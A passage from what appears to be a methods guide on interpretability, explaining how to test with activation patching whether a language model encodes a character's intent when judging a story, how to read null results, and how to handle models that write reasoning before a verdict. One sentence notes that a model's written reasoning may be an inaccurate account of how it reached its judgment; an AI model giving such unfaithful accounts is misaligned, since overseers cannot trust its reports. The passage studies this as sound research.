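| BERT, negation and word relation stored | 67% | 100% | 86% |

A researcher who examined only the third layer of the network that compares pairs would have concluded that the network stores neither relation, and one who tested only the rival causal model would have found nothing in any layer. The score also depends on the size of the subspace. With 16 units per layer, the score at the first layer was 88 per cent when each relation was given one dimension and 100 per cent when it was given eight.

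A model may also store several copies of a factor, as happened with information about who could see whom in the work on characters' beliefs. Patching only one copy can then fail to change the judgment.

The model may not work out intent until it reads the question. While processing the story, it may store only that Ruth aimed the needle at a man's arm, then combine this with other details when the prompt asks whether she did wrong. A search for intent at the story's tokens would then fail, while a search at the question's tokens could succeed. The experimenter can test this by putting the question before the story. If an intent swap at the story's tokens works only in this order, the model computes intent when the question calls for it. Intent computed this way could still determine the verdict.

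She can narrow these possibilities by starting with a patch that must work. If the base and source have the same length and end in the same question, copying the hidden states of all tokens after one layer gives exactly the source's verdict, because the later layers compute only from those states. She can then leave out one group of tokens at a time to find where the effect disappears. If it disappears only when she leaves out two groups together, the model probably has two copies of the information. This procedure finds the information that distinguishes the stories, which may include more than intent, so she still needs exposing pairs at the places it identifies.

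A null result is most convincing when the same search, with as many training pairs and the same subspace size, succeeds on a factor the model has been shown to use. Several plausible causal models should also fail, and patching all likely copies of the representation at once should have no effect.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many models now write several paragraphs of reasoning before they give a verdict, which makes successful and failed swaps harder to interpret. The model's hidden states for the story can affect the verdict directly or through the reasoning the model writes.

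Suppose the experimenter swaps the deliberate intent into the accident story, and the model writes "Ruth meant to hurt him" and concludes that she did wrong. Once that sentence is in the text, the model would probably condemn Ruth even if the patch had no further effect. Suppose instead that the experimenter still swaps the intent but keeps the reasoning from the unpatched run, which includes the sentence "It was an accident". The model may answer "acceptable" because it reads this sentence, so the swap seems to fail even though intent shaped that reasoning.

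Three experiments separate the two routes:

| Hidden states of the story | Written reasoning | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | Written anew after the patch | Both routes together |
| Patched | Kept from the unpatched run | The direct route |
| Unpatched | Taken from the patched run | The route through the text |

If the third experiment changes the verdict and the second doesn't, the model's judgment depends on what it wrote. The written reasoning could still be an inaccurate account of how the model reached that judgment. The swap might have transferred a general sense of badness, which led the patched model to write "Ruth meant to hurt him" as a reason to condemn her. An exposing pair helps here too. With the tattoo as the source and the practice after a refusal as the base, a swap of intent should lead the model to write that Ruth aimed at his arm, but not that he had asked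 for it.

Reasoning also makes the measurements noisier, because the model may write something different each time. If it answers "wrong" in 30 per cent of unpatched runs and 50 per cent of patched ones, the experimenter needs about 90 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. She also can't match tokens between two pieces of reasoning that differ in length and content. The simplest place to patch is therefore the story, before the model starts writing.
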